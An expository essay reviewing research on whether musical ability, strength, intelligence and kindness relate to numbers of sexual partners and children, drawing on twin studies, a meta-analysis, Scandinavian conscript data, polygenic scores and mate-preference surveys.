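Mosing and colleagues compared identical with fraternal twins, which let them divide each correlation into a part due to genes, a part due to shared upbringing and a remainder. Adding the parts back together gives these approximate correlations ("none" means that the correlation was not statistically significant):

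| | Aptitude, men | Aptitude, women | Achievement, men | Achievement, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sexual partners | none | none | none | −0.06 |
| Age at first intercourse | 0.07 | 0.12 | none | 0.20 |
| Interest in casual sex | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Number of children | none | none | 0.12 | none |

Musical people had no more partners than others. If anything, they started having sex later, and they were less interested in casual sex. The only result in the predicted direction was that men with higher musical achievement had slightly more children.

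That exception matters because number of children is the only one of these measures that comes close to fitness, but the correlation is weak. If the relationship is linear and both quantities are normally distributed, the most accomplished 1 per cent of men would average about a third of a standard deviation above the mean in number of children, and nearly four in ten of them would have fewer children than average. Genes account for essentially all of the correlation in the twin model, as the courtship hypothesis requires, but the estimate is so imprecise that the genetic part could easily be zero (p = 0.19). Mehr and colleagues dismiss the study's positive results as weak and no stronger in men than in women. For number of children, the correlation was significant only in men, although that doesn't establish that the sexes differ.

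Musical achievement predicted how many children men had, but musical aptitude did not. Achievement is a fairer test of whether music helps men attract partners, because a possible partner hears a man play but never sees his score on a pitch test. It is also harder to interpret, because a man who has kept up an instrument for twenty years is probably disciplined, and disciplined men may be more likely to start families whether or not anyone hears them play. In a passage that Pacific Standard quotes, Mosing and colleagues similarly write that musical ability may be "a good-dad or good-partner indicator" that signals discipline and conscientiousness, and that musicians might attract better partners without attracting more of them.

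The courtship hypothesis also predicts that musical ability shares genes with other signs of a well-functioning brain, and the twin data gave this some support. Musical aptitude correlated with intelligence at about 0.37 in men and 0.34 in women, and in men shared genes accounted for roughly two thirds of the correlation. But Steven Pinker's view that music is a by-product of other mental abilities also predicts this.

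The youngest twins were only about 27 when they reported how many children they had, so many had not finished having children, although the twin models did allow for age. As *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* notes, most of the measures came from surveys not designed to test this hypothesis. The study is reasonable evidence that musical skill makes little difference to how many children people have in present-day Sweden. It can't show whether the same was true before contraception, when a man with many partners would usually have had more children than a man with few.

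### Choosing a musician

People might still prefer musical partners, whatever the effect on their number of children. Guy Madison and two colleagues at Umeå University tested this in 2018 with 27 women and 27 men. According to Pacific Standard's *Musical Ability Is Attractive in a Potential Mate*, each participant looked at photographs of people of the opposite sex while listening to 30-second improvisations on drums, violin or alto saxophone. Madison's team picked these instruments because poor playing is easier to hear on them than on a piano or guitar. They told participants that the person in the photograph was playing, but they paired the same faces with playing at three skill levels, from beginner to expert.

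In general, better musical playing made both men and women more attractive. The effect was larger on women's ratings of men than on men's ratings of women, as the courtship hypothesis implies. *Music's Evolutionary Role In Sexual Selection*, the research team's summary in Science Trends, reports that women preferred expert players to merely competent ones as long-term partners and rated them as more intelligent, healthier and higher in status. But women were no keener to date the expert players, sleep with them or have a brief relationship with them.

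Better playing did not make players seem like better parents. This weakens the suggestion that musical ability indicates a good father, at least if women are supposed to notice.

The experiment is small, and better playing is also more pleasant to hear, which may make people feel warmer towards whoever is in front of them. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* cites studies in which enjoyable background music made women rate photographs of men as more attractive. It also cites a study in which women were more likely to accept a friend request on a social network from a man whose profile picture showed him holding a guitar. Anyone can hold a guitar, so the women can't have been responding to a signal that is hard to fake. They may have associated guitars with a kind of man they liked. Madison's team acknowledge that their participants might have used musical skill as a stand-in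 for intelligence, and that nobody knows whether skill at poetry, cooking or downhill skiing would have had the same effect.

More recent experiments have had similar results to Madison's. *Darwin’s sexual selection hypothesis revisited* reports that musicality increases sexual attraction in both sexes. The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* cites a study that found similar sexual activity among musicians and non-musicians. People seem to want musical partners, but they want other things more. In research on married people's mate preferences, the factor closest to musical ability was "artistic-intelligent", which *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* ranks third. It explained 4.5 per cent of the variance in preferences, compared with 16 per cent for "kind and considerate" and 6.9 per cent for "socially exciting",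 and it covers intelligence as well as art.

### Bonds, signals and by-products

If courtship explains only a little about music, its presence in every known culture needs another explanation. Savage and colleagues argue that music evolved because it bonds people. A steady beat and repeated patterns make sounds predictable, which lets many people sing and move in time. Succeeding at this together is rewarding, and people come to associate the good feeling with one another. Singing bonds a whole group at once. Other primates bond by grooming one another, usually in pairs, which takes too much time once a group has more than about 20 members.

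The benefits they list include more allies, more success in raising children and finding mates, and more effective coalitions. They see no need to pick one of these as the purpose of music, just as there is no need to decide whether vision is for finding food or for spotting predators. They also think that music began as a cultural invention and that genes for musical capacities spread afterwards, just as the ability of some adults to digest milk spread after people started dairy farming.

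Mehr and colleagues object that this leaves the group open to free-riders. If singing together made everyone more generous, someone born with a mutation that blocked this effect would receive the others' generosity without returning it. The mutation should then spread until singing no longer made anyone generous. They also doubt that music is a sensible way to coordinate a group, since talking takes less effort and the person who keeps a rowing crew in time, for example, shouts "row!" rather than singing it.

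Mehr and colleagues' own theory is that music evolved as a signal that listeners can trust. When several wolves howl at once, a listener learns that the pack has at least that many members. People who sing and dance in sync likewise reveal their number and how well they work together, which would be useful for potential allies and enemies to know. Mehr and colleagues think lullabies have a separate origin. Human infants are helpless for a long time and depend on their parents' attention, and singing to a baby shows that the parent is attending to it.

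The remaining possibility is Pinker's view that music is "auditory cheesecake", a confection that pleases faculties which evolved for other purposes. Mehr and colleagues reply that music is universal, that newborns are sensitive to rhythm and melody, that some people have deficits specific to music, and that flutes date back at least 40,000 years. They concede that none of these points alone refutes Pinker. Music could be universal just because it is pleasant and easy to make, so the specific deficits seem to be their best evidence.

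These theories differ on whether a taste for music ever tracked fitness, and whose. If music evolved for courtship, people who liked good playing chose better mates. If it evolved for bonding, people who enjoyed singing together gained allies even if they sang badly, so comparing good and bad singers would miss the benefit. On the signalling theory, a taste for music helped outsiders judge a group and infants tell when a parent was paying attention. If Pinker is right, the taste may never have raised anyone's fitness. The Swedish twin data are relevant mainly to the courtship theory.

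### Loving music without being good at it

Nearly all this research measures ability, but most people who say music matters to them mean that they love listening to it. Ability and enjoyment are fairly separate. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025) reports on 9,169 Swedish twins who answered a questionnaire about how rewarding they find music and took tests of musical perception. Genetic differences accounted for up to 54 per cent of the variation in enjoyment. About 70 per cent of that genetic contribution was unrelated to how well people perceived music or how sensitive they were to rewards in general.

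So a person can have a poor ear and still love music, partly for genetic reasons. We therefore can't assume that the results on aptitude and number of children also hold for enjoyment. A direct test would compare how many children people with musical anhedonia and people who love music have. If the numbers were equal, this would suggest that enjoying music doesn't affect reproductive success today.

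People can want to play music even when it does not increase their reproductive fitness. Imagine a woman of thirty who plays a digital piano through headphones for an hour every evening and never performs. After ten years, she has played for about 3,650 hours, but no possible partner, ally, rival or infant has heard her. She has therefore received none of the benefits described in theories of courtship, bonding and signalling. She has still used time and energy, which Mehr and colleagues count as a real burden of music because people could use them for something that increases reproductive success more directly, such as producing food.

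Someone who spends hours playing an instrument alone through headphones may well be delighted with how she spent them. If she had wanted musical skill for the sake of descendants, she would have unplugged the headphones so that others could hear her, or given up. Anyone who judged from her reproductive fitness whether she has what she wants would get the wrong answer. Listening to recordings is an even more common example, since a recording gives people the pleasure of company while they are alone.

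### Strength and number of children

Athletic ability has a more obvious use than musical ability, and there is better evidence that it is associated with having children, at least for men. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* (Lidborg, Cross and colleagues, 2022) combined 474 results from 96 studies with 177,044 participants. Of the six traits it examined that differ between men and women, only one, called body masculinity, is close to athletic ability. It covers strength, muscle and body shape but not speed, endurance or skill, so a marathon runner or a goalkeeper might score low.

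They grouped the outcomes into mating, such as number of sexual partners and age at first sex, and reproduction, such as number of children and age at first birth. They also separated populations where women average three or more children from those where they average fewer, which is roughly the line between places without widespread contraception and places with it. These are the average correlations, with a dagger marking those that were still significant after correction for the large number of tests and a dash marking those with too few samples to calculate.

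| Trait | Mating, low fertility | Mating, high fertility | Reproduction, low fertility | Reproduction, high fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, muscle and body shape | 0.135† | 0.105 | – | 0.163† |
| Low voice | 0.129† | – | – | 0.136 |
| Testosterone | 0.099† | – | – | – |
| Height | 0.055† | 0.089 | −0.037 | 0.034 |
| Masculine face | 0.089 | – | – | 0.099 |
| Masculine finger-length ratio | 0.038 | – | 0.083 | 0.083 |

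Of the traits studied, only strength and muscle were significantly linked to both mating and reproduction. The correlation of 0.163 with reproduction comes from 626 men in seven samples, mostly foragers and small-scale farmers. On the same assumptions as before, the strongest 1 per cent of such men would average a little over 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in reproduction, and about a third of them would be below the mean. A correlation this small can still matter over many generations, as Lidborg and colleagues note, but it is nearly useless for predicting how one man's life will go.

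The link between body masculinity and reproduction looks fairly sturdy. Across all samples, the correlation fell from 0.143 to 0.112 but remained significant when the analysis used only unpublished results, which researchers have less reason to exaggerate. The evidence is less secure for the number of surviving children, the measure that matters most here. That correlation was 0.192, but it comes from 205 men, and the plausible range runs from just below zero to 0.44.

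They also tested only for straight-line relationships. Some studies suggest that moderately masculine men do best. If so, getting stronger would stop helping at some point.

One theory of why stronger men would have more children is that masculine traits reveal good genes for resisting disease. Masculine men's children should then be more likely to survive, but Lidborg and colleagues found no relationship between masculinity and children's deaths across all six traits together (r = 0.002). This is not decisive, because it rests on only 22 results. Researchers have most often applied the theory to masculine faces, which had almost no correlation with the number of children men had in high-fertility populations (r = 0.003). The alternative is that strong men compete better with other men for resources, status and partners, which fits the results for strength and requires no difference in the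 children's health.

Almost nothing is known about how strength affects reproduction under modern conditions. Lidborg and colleagues found one relevant low-fertility sample, of 271 Swiss men. Including it lowers the average correlation from 0.163 to 0.143, so the link was presumably weaker there. Researchers who study industrialised countries usually count sexual partners instead of children, often among university students, because they assume that more partners would once have meant more children. Lidborg and colleagues doubt that partner counts are a good substitute. Taller men in low-fertility populations report more partners, yet in high-fertility populations height has no reliable link with reproduction. Their doubt also makes the Swedish musicians' unremarkable number of partners somewhat weaker evidence against the courtship theory of music.

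### Hunting

Strong men may have had more children partly because they brought home more food. Lidborg and colleagues describe a study of 51 men among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Men with strong upper bodies and low voices had higher reproductive success, apparently because they were known as good hunters. Among men with equally good hunting reputations, strength no longer made a clear difference.

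This result is only suggestive because the sample was 51 men. A man's reputation for hunting is also different from the number of animals he kills, and the Hadza might overrate strong men as hunters. *Substantial but Misunderstood Human Sexual Dimorphism* cites evidence from 33 non-industrial societies, in which men with higher status tended to have higher fitness. Some of those studies measured status by hunting ability, but others used physical formidability, wealth or political influence, so the overall result doesn't show how much hunting itself contributes.

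If the Hadza result is right, stronger Hadza men have more children because their neighbours hunt, talk about who is good at it and act on what they hear. Where people don't hunt, a man can be just as strong, and want strength just as much, without his strength leading to more children. This may be true of an office worker who lifts weights three times a week, though his strength might still help him have children in other ways, such as by impressing people at the gym or helping him live longer.

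### Women

There is much less evidence about women. The meta-analysis covers only men, and the best explanation of its results involves men competing with men, so the fact that strong men had more descendants is weak evidence that athletic women did too. Men have 61 per cent more muscle than women and 90 per cent greater upper-body strength, which is another reason to suspect that selection on strength worked differently in the two sexes. Lidborg and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which grip strength and voice predicted reproductive success among women of the Himba, an indigenous group in Namibia. That result could easily reflect general health, since a healthy woman is likely to have both a strong grip and less trouble bearing children.

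### Training against fitness

People can also pursue athletic ability in ways that make having children harder. Women who train very hard without eating enough may stop ovulating. Men who take anabolic steroids to build muscle can suppress their sperm production. Athletes who know about these effects and carry on are choosing their athletic goals over their fertility, at least temporarily. Many other athletes put off having children until they retire, and some lose the chance as a result.

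These cases are extreme. Ordinary exercise makes people healthier and probably doesn't harm their fertility, so for most people, strength is more likely than musical ability to go with reproductive fitness. But a runner who is told that her training has stopped her periods does not usually lose interest in running, because she still has her coach, her teammates and the feeling of a good race.

Watching sport contributes even less to reproductive fitness than playing it. A man who watches football every Saturday admires strength and speed as sincerely as a Hadza villager admires a good hunter. He keeps watching even though it doesn't make him stronger, bring him meat or help him get to know the players.

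## Intelligence

Researchers know far more about how family size relates to intelligence than about how it relates to music or strength, because Sweden and Norway tested nearly every young man for military service and recorded how many children he had. In both countries, men who scored higher had slightly more children. But in Iceland, Britain and the United States, people whose genes predict more schooling have had slightly fewer. Much of the difference between these results comes from whom each team studied, what it measured and how old those people were when it counted their children.

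### A general fitness factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern general intelligence. Miller has proposed that general intelligence is part of a general fitness factor that also covers health and fertility. Everyone carries a mutation load of many slightly harmful mutations, and some people carry more than others. A very large number of genes help to build and run the brain, so a heavy load should lower intelligence a little, and the same mutations should do some damage elsewhere in the body. If so, intelligence is a fitness indicator that also reflects the state of the rest of the body, such as the immune system.

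The theory predicts that signs of good condition should be correlated even when they have no obvious connection. *Intelligence and semen quality are positively correlated* (Arden, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2009) reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.19 between general intelligence and three measures of semen quality in 425 American veterans. This is surprising, since studying doesn't raise a man's sperm count. But mutations are only one possible cause. A childhood illness or years of bad food might harm both the brain and the testes. Mate choice could also produce the correlation. If intelligent women tend to marry healthy men, their children inherit genes for both traits, so the traits become correlated even though no gene affects both.

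Another objection comes from genetics. If differences in intelligence were mostly due to mutation load, variants that lower intelligence should generally reduce fitness too. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, describe an exception in Iceland. One version of a stretch of chromosome 17 is associated with less schooling, and other researchers have linked it to a smaller skull capacity. Icelanders who carry it have more children and have them earlier, and previous work found signs that selection had favoured it. One variant can't refute the theory, but mutation load seems a better explanation of severe intellectual disability, which a single mutation can cause, than of the difference between an IQ of 105 and one of 120.

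### How much intelligence people want

Few of the surveys in which people rate intelligence highly in a partner ask how much they want. *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence* (Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi, 2018) did. On average, a partner's appeal rose with intelligence up to the 90th percentile (an IQ of about 120) and was lower at the 99th (about 135). Most people apparently want a partner who is clearly brighter than average but not as bright as possible. This fits poorly with the idea that they are choosing good genes, since a lower mutation load should always be better. They may also want someone who finds the same things funny or who won't make them feel slow.

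In *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive in videos and live interactions*, Driebe and colleagues (2021) tested reactions to real people rather than imaginary partners. In one study, 179 women watched videos of 88 men who had taken an intelligence test. In the other, men and women met on speed dates. Participants in both studies could judge intelligence somewhat better than chance, but they did not find more intelligent people more appealing as partners.

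That result counts against the theory that a display of intelligence attracts a mate at a first meeting. It is weaker evidence about whom people marry, because a speed date lasts a few minutes and some of the advantages of a clever partner take years to appear. A woman who doesn't care how fast a stranger solves puzzles may still come to value a husband who can follow an argument and fill in a tax return. People also do much of their choosing before any date, when they pick a university, a job or a circle of friends.

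The studies of attraction don't address how much people want to be intelligent themselves. A thought experiment suggests that they want it strongly. Few people would accept an operation that lowered their IQ by 20 points, even if it guaranteed them one more child.

### Conscripts in Sweden and Norway

The evidence on intelligence and fertility in pre-industrial societies is indirect, because nobody gave people there intelligence tests and then counted their children. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) cites research showing that people of higher status had more children in a wide variety of these societies. If intelligence helped people gain status, more intelligent people probably had larger families, but it is a guess that intelligence helped.

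The Swedish data are much better. The law required all men to take the army's tests, usually at 18 to 20, which covered logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability. Kolk and Barclay linked the results of 779,146 men to the birth registers and followed the men to at least age 45. Men in the lowest of nine bands, with an IQ below 76, had 1.41 children on average. The average for all men was 1.80, and in every band above the median it was between 1.87 and 1.89. Another 2 per cent of men came to the examination but did not take the intelligence test, probably because of disabilities, and they averaged 1.0 children.

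So the relationship is mostly a matter of low scorers having few children. Above the median, a higher score made almost no difference.

Kolk and Barclay compared brothers with the same two parents to check whether clever men have more children only because they come from richer or more stable families. The gap was larger in this comparison. Men in the lowest band of intelligence had 0.56 fewer children than men of median intelligence, and men in the highest band had 0.09 more. The pattern also held among men with the same level of education.

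Most of the gap came from childless men. About 20 per cent of Swedish men had no children, and roughly twice that share had none in the lowest-scoring band. Low-scoring fathers were more likely than others to have five or more children, but such families were too rare to change the averages. Low scorers were also more likely to have children with more than one woman, so the higher scorers had larger families because they stayed with one partner. This fits poorly with the idea that intelligence helps men attract many mates. Kolk and Barclay suggest that men with low scores may have worse health, less money or more trouble finding a partner, any of which could produce the gap even if women don't care about intelligence itself.

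Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, report much the same for 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. The average number of children a man had by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5 across those birth years, but higher scorers continued to have more children than lower scorers, by about the same margin.

Both effects are small. In Sweden, an additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.07 more children. The averages for Norwegian men followed to age 50 imply a difference of about 0.06. If family size has a standard deviation of around 1.2 children, the correlation is between 0.05 and 0.06, about half the size of the link between musical achievement and number of children among the male Swedish twins.

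### Scores built from genes

The studies that point the other way mostly use polygenic scores. To build one, researchers first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each common variant goes with some outcome, such as years of schooling. They then add up a new person's variants, weighted by those estimates. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* gives the formula, as that article writes it, for person i:

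score of i = Σ W_j G_ij

G_ij is the person's genotype at position j, usually the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2), and W_j is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.04 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.03. The Icelandic score uses about 620,000 positions.

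A genetic score for education isn't a measure of intelligence, because it counts any variant that goes with more schooling, whatever the reason. A variant might make people more patient, healthier or less likely to smoke. It might also have worked through their parents, who carried it too and read to them more. Kong and colleagues' score explains 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling among Icelanders. Among 1,577 Icelanders who took an IQ test, a score one standard deviation higher went with 3.8 more IQ points. That implies a correlation of about 0.25, which leaves about 94 per cent of the variation in IQ unexplained.

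Kong and colleagues compared this score with family size in 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, counting children only if they survived their first year. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. They also had their first child later, by 0.59 years for women and 0.44 for men. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) had already found an association in the same direction in about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953.

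*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) repeated the analysis in Britain with 409,629 people and 33 scores. Again, scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health were associated with having fewer children. These associations were strongest among people who had low incomes or little education, had children young, or lived without a partner.

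### Why the results differ

Here are the results that can be put on a common scale.

| Study | People | Measure | Children per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolk and Barclay | Swedish men | Intelligence test | +0.07 |
| Bratsberg and Rogeberg | Norwegian men | Intelligence test | +0.06 |
| Kong and colleagues | Icelandic men | Education score | −0.054 |
| Kong and colleagues | Icelandic women | Education score | −0.084 |

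The results for men conflict less than they seem to, because the measures differ so much. An Icelandic man whose education score is one standard deviation higher is only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in intelligence. If intelligence affected family size in Iceland as it did in Sweden, that difference would give him about 0.02 more children. Other traits that the score reflects could easily outweigh this effect. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score reflects a tendency to plan ahead and delay rewards, which might well lead people to put off having children. They found that Icelandic men with more years of schooling had very slightly more children, while men with higher scores had fewer. Since schooling and the education score can be related to family size in opposite directions in the same men, it isn't surprising that an intelligence test and the score can be too.

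The timing of births matters even more. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women of 21 or younger and men of 22 or younger, the link between the score and family size disappeared. In Sweden, men with the lowest intelligence scores had their first child at 27.6 on average, and those with the highest at 31. Before the age of 30, low-scoring men had twice as many children as the highest scorers, but the order later reversed. Kolk and Barclay point out that many older studies counted children too early, and that studies of schoolchildren or survey volunteers often missed people of low ability, who were the most likely to be childless.

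The Icelandic data may have a milder version of the second problem. Only about 10 per cent of the men in Kong and colleagues' analysis had no children, half the Swedish figure. The earlier birth years must explain part of the difference, but men with serious disabilities were probably also less likely to give a blood sample to a genetics project. If so, the analysis leaves out some men like those who produced the Swedish result.

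Neither explanation removes the difference between the sexes. The Scandinavian armies rarely tested women, so the registers can't show whether intelligent women also had more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a 2018 review by Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie, which concluded that intelligence has been associated with smaller families in modern Western societies. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also note that other studies find a stronger association in women.

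Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic reason why ability might raise the number of children in some people and lower it in others. Suppose someone has one unit of time, earns a wage W for it and gives up a fraction b of it for each of N children. Their income is Y = (1 − bN)W, and their utility is u(Y) + aN, where a is how much they like having children. When the wage rises, the appeal of another child changes by

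−b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y)

The first term is negative, because an hour with a child now costs more in lost pay. The second is positive, because an extra pound matters less to a richer person, so losing pay matters less too. With the paper's utility function, the two terms add up to −b(1 − σ)Y^(−σ), where σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If σ is below 1, higher earning power means fewer children, but the effect shrinks as income rises. The effect is also larger when b is larger, as b is for a parent raising children alone.

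This matches the British pattern, in which the effects were several times larger in the poorest group than in the richest. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* similarly reports that selection on the timing of births was generally strongest among the least educated parents. The model might also explain the difference between the sexes, if women give up more working time for each child. But it can't explain everything. Education accounted for only about a quarter of the typical effect in Britain, and among women in Iceland, higher scores went with fewer children even when Kong and colleagues compared women with the same schooling.

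### Ancient DNA

All these people lived in the last century or so. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) looks further back, using DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. A variant can become common in such data because people who carried it moved in, so the paper tests whether the date at which someone lived helps to predict their variants once their ancestry is taken into account. The score for height appeared to change enormously over time before this correction, but the change was no longer significant after it.

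The score for intelligence passed the test. It rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the selection happened before about 2,000 years ago. Kong and colleagues put the Icelandic decline at 0.010 standard deviations a decade, about 16 times the average rate at which the schooling score rose in the ancient data.

Akbari and colleagues are rightly careful not to conclude that selection favoured intelligent people for thousands of years. The scores describe what the variants do in modern industrial societies, but for most of the period there were no schools or intelligence tests, and the same variants may have spread because of some other effect. The variants behind higher test scores overlap heavily with those that protect against traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people stored fat.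 Akbari and colleagues also couldn't tell whether selection favoured the cognitive part of the schooling score or the rest of it, and they found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

In 2019, Sohail and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had overestimated selection on height because they hadn't fully corrected for differences in ancestry. To guard against this error, Akbari and colleagues recalculated the schooling score using effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those of ancient Europe, and still found the rise. When they used effects measured within families, which avoid the problem altogether, the evidence was in the same direction but much weaker. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, which appeared before these results, urges caution about dramatic claims that selection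 has made populations differ. Akbari and colleagues' result concerns change over time within one region, so it is no basis for ranking living populations.

At most, then, something related to what intelligence tests measure probably raised fitness in one part of the world for several thousand years. This somewhat supports the idea that a preference for clever partners once raised fitness, though ten thousand years is a small part of the time in which such a preference could have evolved.

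### Wanting intelligence at the cost of children

Research on preferences gives no evidence that Swedish men want at least average intelligence but care little about having more, or that Icelandic women want fewer of the genes that help people through school. Someone who inferred preferences only from numbers of children would reach both conclusions.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui looked for evidence in Britain that having a few well-educated children leads to more descendants in the long run, and found none. People from larger families tended to have slightly more children themselves.

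In Iceland, women with 20 years of schooling had, on average, about 0.45 fewer children than women with 10. Schooling may not have caused all of that difference, but even if it did, and parents knew this, very few would take a daughter out of university so that she would have more children.

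## Trustworthiness and kindness

Kindness, like intelligence, ranks near the top in surveys of what people want in a partner, but it is harder to see how it raised anyone's fitness. Generous people give away food and time they could have spent on their own children, and honest traders pass up profits that dishonest ones take.

Kindness also differs from trustworthiness, which means doing what others are relying on you to do. Many people have a kind friend who cares how they fare but never turns up on time. The studies that count sexual partners or children measure kindness and generosity, so they are only indirect evidence about honesty.

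### How honesty can pay

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping someone unrelated can benefit the helper if the favour is returned later. Two farmers who help with each other's harvest every year both have a reason to turn up, because if one stays away, the other can do the same next time. Reputation extends this to people who have never dealt with each other, since a third farmer may have heard who stayed away. But a bad reputation only hurts someone if others can act on it, most simply by dealing with somebody else, which biologists call partner choice.

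Suppose fishing takes two people and each pair lands six baskets a season. Honest partners take three each. A cheat hides part of the catch, so he goes home with five and his partner with one. Nearly everyone in the village is honest, people fish for ten seasons, and more baskets mean more surviving children.

If a headman draws lots for the pairs each season, an honest person ends up with 30 baskets and a cheat with 50. By the second season everyone may know who the cheat is, but whoever draws him still has to fish with him.

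Now let people choose their partners. The cheat gets five baskets in his first season, as before. Once a partner catches him, the news spreads, nobody fishes with him again, and he gets nothing. If the chance of being caught in any season is d, he is still fishing in the second season with probability 1 − d, in the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. His expected total is

5 × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)⁹]

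| Chance of being caught each season | Cheat, pairs drawn by lot | Cheat, partners chosen | Honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 50 | 22 | 30 |
| 12% | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Honesty is never an advantage when a headman assigns fishing partners. When people choose their own, it is an advantage as long as cheats have more than about a 12 per cent chance of being found out each season. The advantage also depends on having plenty of honest people to choose from. If the only person free to fish is a known cheat, people will still fish with him, because one basket of fish is better than none.

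Partner choice can lead people to be generous as well as honest. Someone who offered partners three and a half baskets would give up a little each season but would never be left without a partner. *Altruism predicts mating success in humans* (Arnocky, Piche and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which participants competed to be more generous than one another when observers could choose whom to associate with.

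### Virtue as courtship

Choosing a mate is a high-stakes form of partner choice. In *Sexual selection for moral virtues* (2007), Miller argues that both sexes chose mates partly for kindness, fidelity, magnanimity and heroism, and that these virtues spread as a result. He credits Darwin with an early version of the idea. He says a virtue can be a sign of good genes, skill as a parent or reliability as a partner. Giving food away is a convincing sign because a hungry or sickly person can't keep doing it for long.

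People say they want kind partners. Buss (1989), in *Sex differences in human mate preferences*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in 37 cultures. His five predictions concerned differences in how men and women value traits such as earning capacity and youth, but when participants ranked a list of traits, both sexes put kindness and intelligence at the top.

Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, questioned 14,399 people in person. Buss had asked how important some traits were, but a low answer is ambiguous. Someone who calls money unimportant might not care how much a partner has, or might strongly prefer a partner of modest means. So they instead asked participants to describe an ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 (for example, "very unkind") to 7 ("very kind").

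| Trait of the ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 |
| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 |

Women asked for slightly more kindness than men, by about 0.12 standard deviations. The gap was widest in the United States, at 0.23, while in Uganda men asked for slightly more than women.

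Participants in the newer survey didn't have to choose between traits in an ideal partner, so they could rate them all highly. Buss's ranking is better evidence that people would put kindness first if they had to give something up. The newer survey gives a better idea of how much kindness they want, though neither study measures whom people marry.

The demand for kindness doesn't settle whether Miller is right about genes. A kind husband is more likely to get up when the baby cries, so a woman would have reason to want one even if kindness revealed nothing about genetic quality. Preferences for brief relationships are a better test, because a man who leaves the next morning contributes only his genes. Arnocky and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Barclay showed people invented dating advertisements, some of which hinted at altruism. Both sexes found altruists more desirable for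 a long-term relationship. Women also preferred them for a single date, but altruism made neither sex more desirable for a one-night stand. Some later studies did find that altruistic men were more desirable for short-term relationships, so the question is still open, but on balance people seem to want kindness mostly for what a kind partner will do.

### Partners and children

Arnocky and colleagues tested whether altruists are more successful at finding mates. Their first study surveyed 192 women and 105 men in northern Ontario, with an average age of 21, about their sexual history and how often they did things like giving blood or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. After the researchers adjusted for age and personality, men who scored one point higher on the five-point altruism scale reported about six more lifetime partners, a standardised effect of 0.40. Among women, altruism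 made no significant difference.

People who exaggerate their good deeds might also exaggerate their number of sexual partners. The second study therefore measured altruism by entering 524 students in a draw for $100 and asking whether they would give any of it to charity if they won. About 65 per cent said they would. The men who would donate reported three more lifetime partners than those who wouldn't, a standardised effect of 0.18, even after adjustment for narcissism and a tendency to give flattering answers. The difference for women was again not significant. Donors of both sexes reported more casual partners, but they did not rate themselves as more desirable or have sex more often within their relationships.

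Judd, Mills and Allen repeated the first study in *Altruism Does Not Predict Mating Success in Humans* (2023) and found no association with any of these outcomes for either sex. PsyPost's *Contrary to prior findings new study suggests altruism does not predict mating* raises the possibility that the replication's Australian participants differ from Canadians. A more ordinary explanation is that the first estimate was too high. Only 116 of the replication's 445 participants were men, but an effect of 0.40 would still have been hard to miss among them. An effect of 0.18 would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance, so a weak link could still exist.

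The direction of causation is also uncertain. The Psychologist points out that having more sex might make people feel generous. Having more partners also doesn't necessarily mean having more children, and Arnocky and colleagues accept that contraception weakens the connection between the two. The studies of strong men and musicians had the same problem.

In *Generosity pays*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) did count children, using two surveys that questioned people once and two that followed the same people over time. Unselfish people tended to have more children in both kinds of survey, and in both Europe and America. According to Neuroscience News' *Have Being Selfish Affects Reproduction and Earnings*, the researchers measured attitudes by asking how important people thought it was to help others and care about their welfare, and behaviour by asking how often and how much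 they gave time or money.

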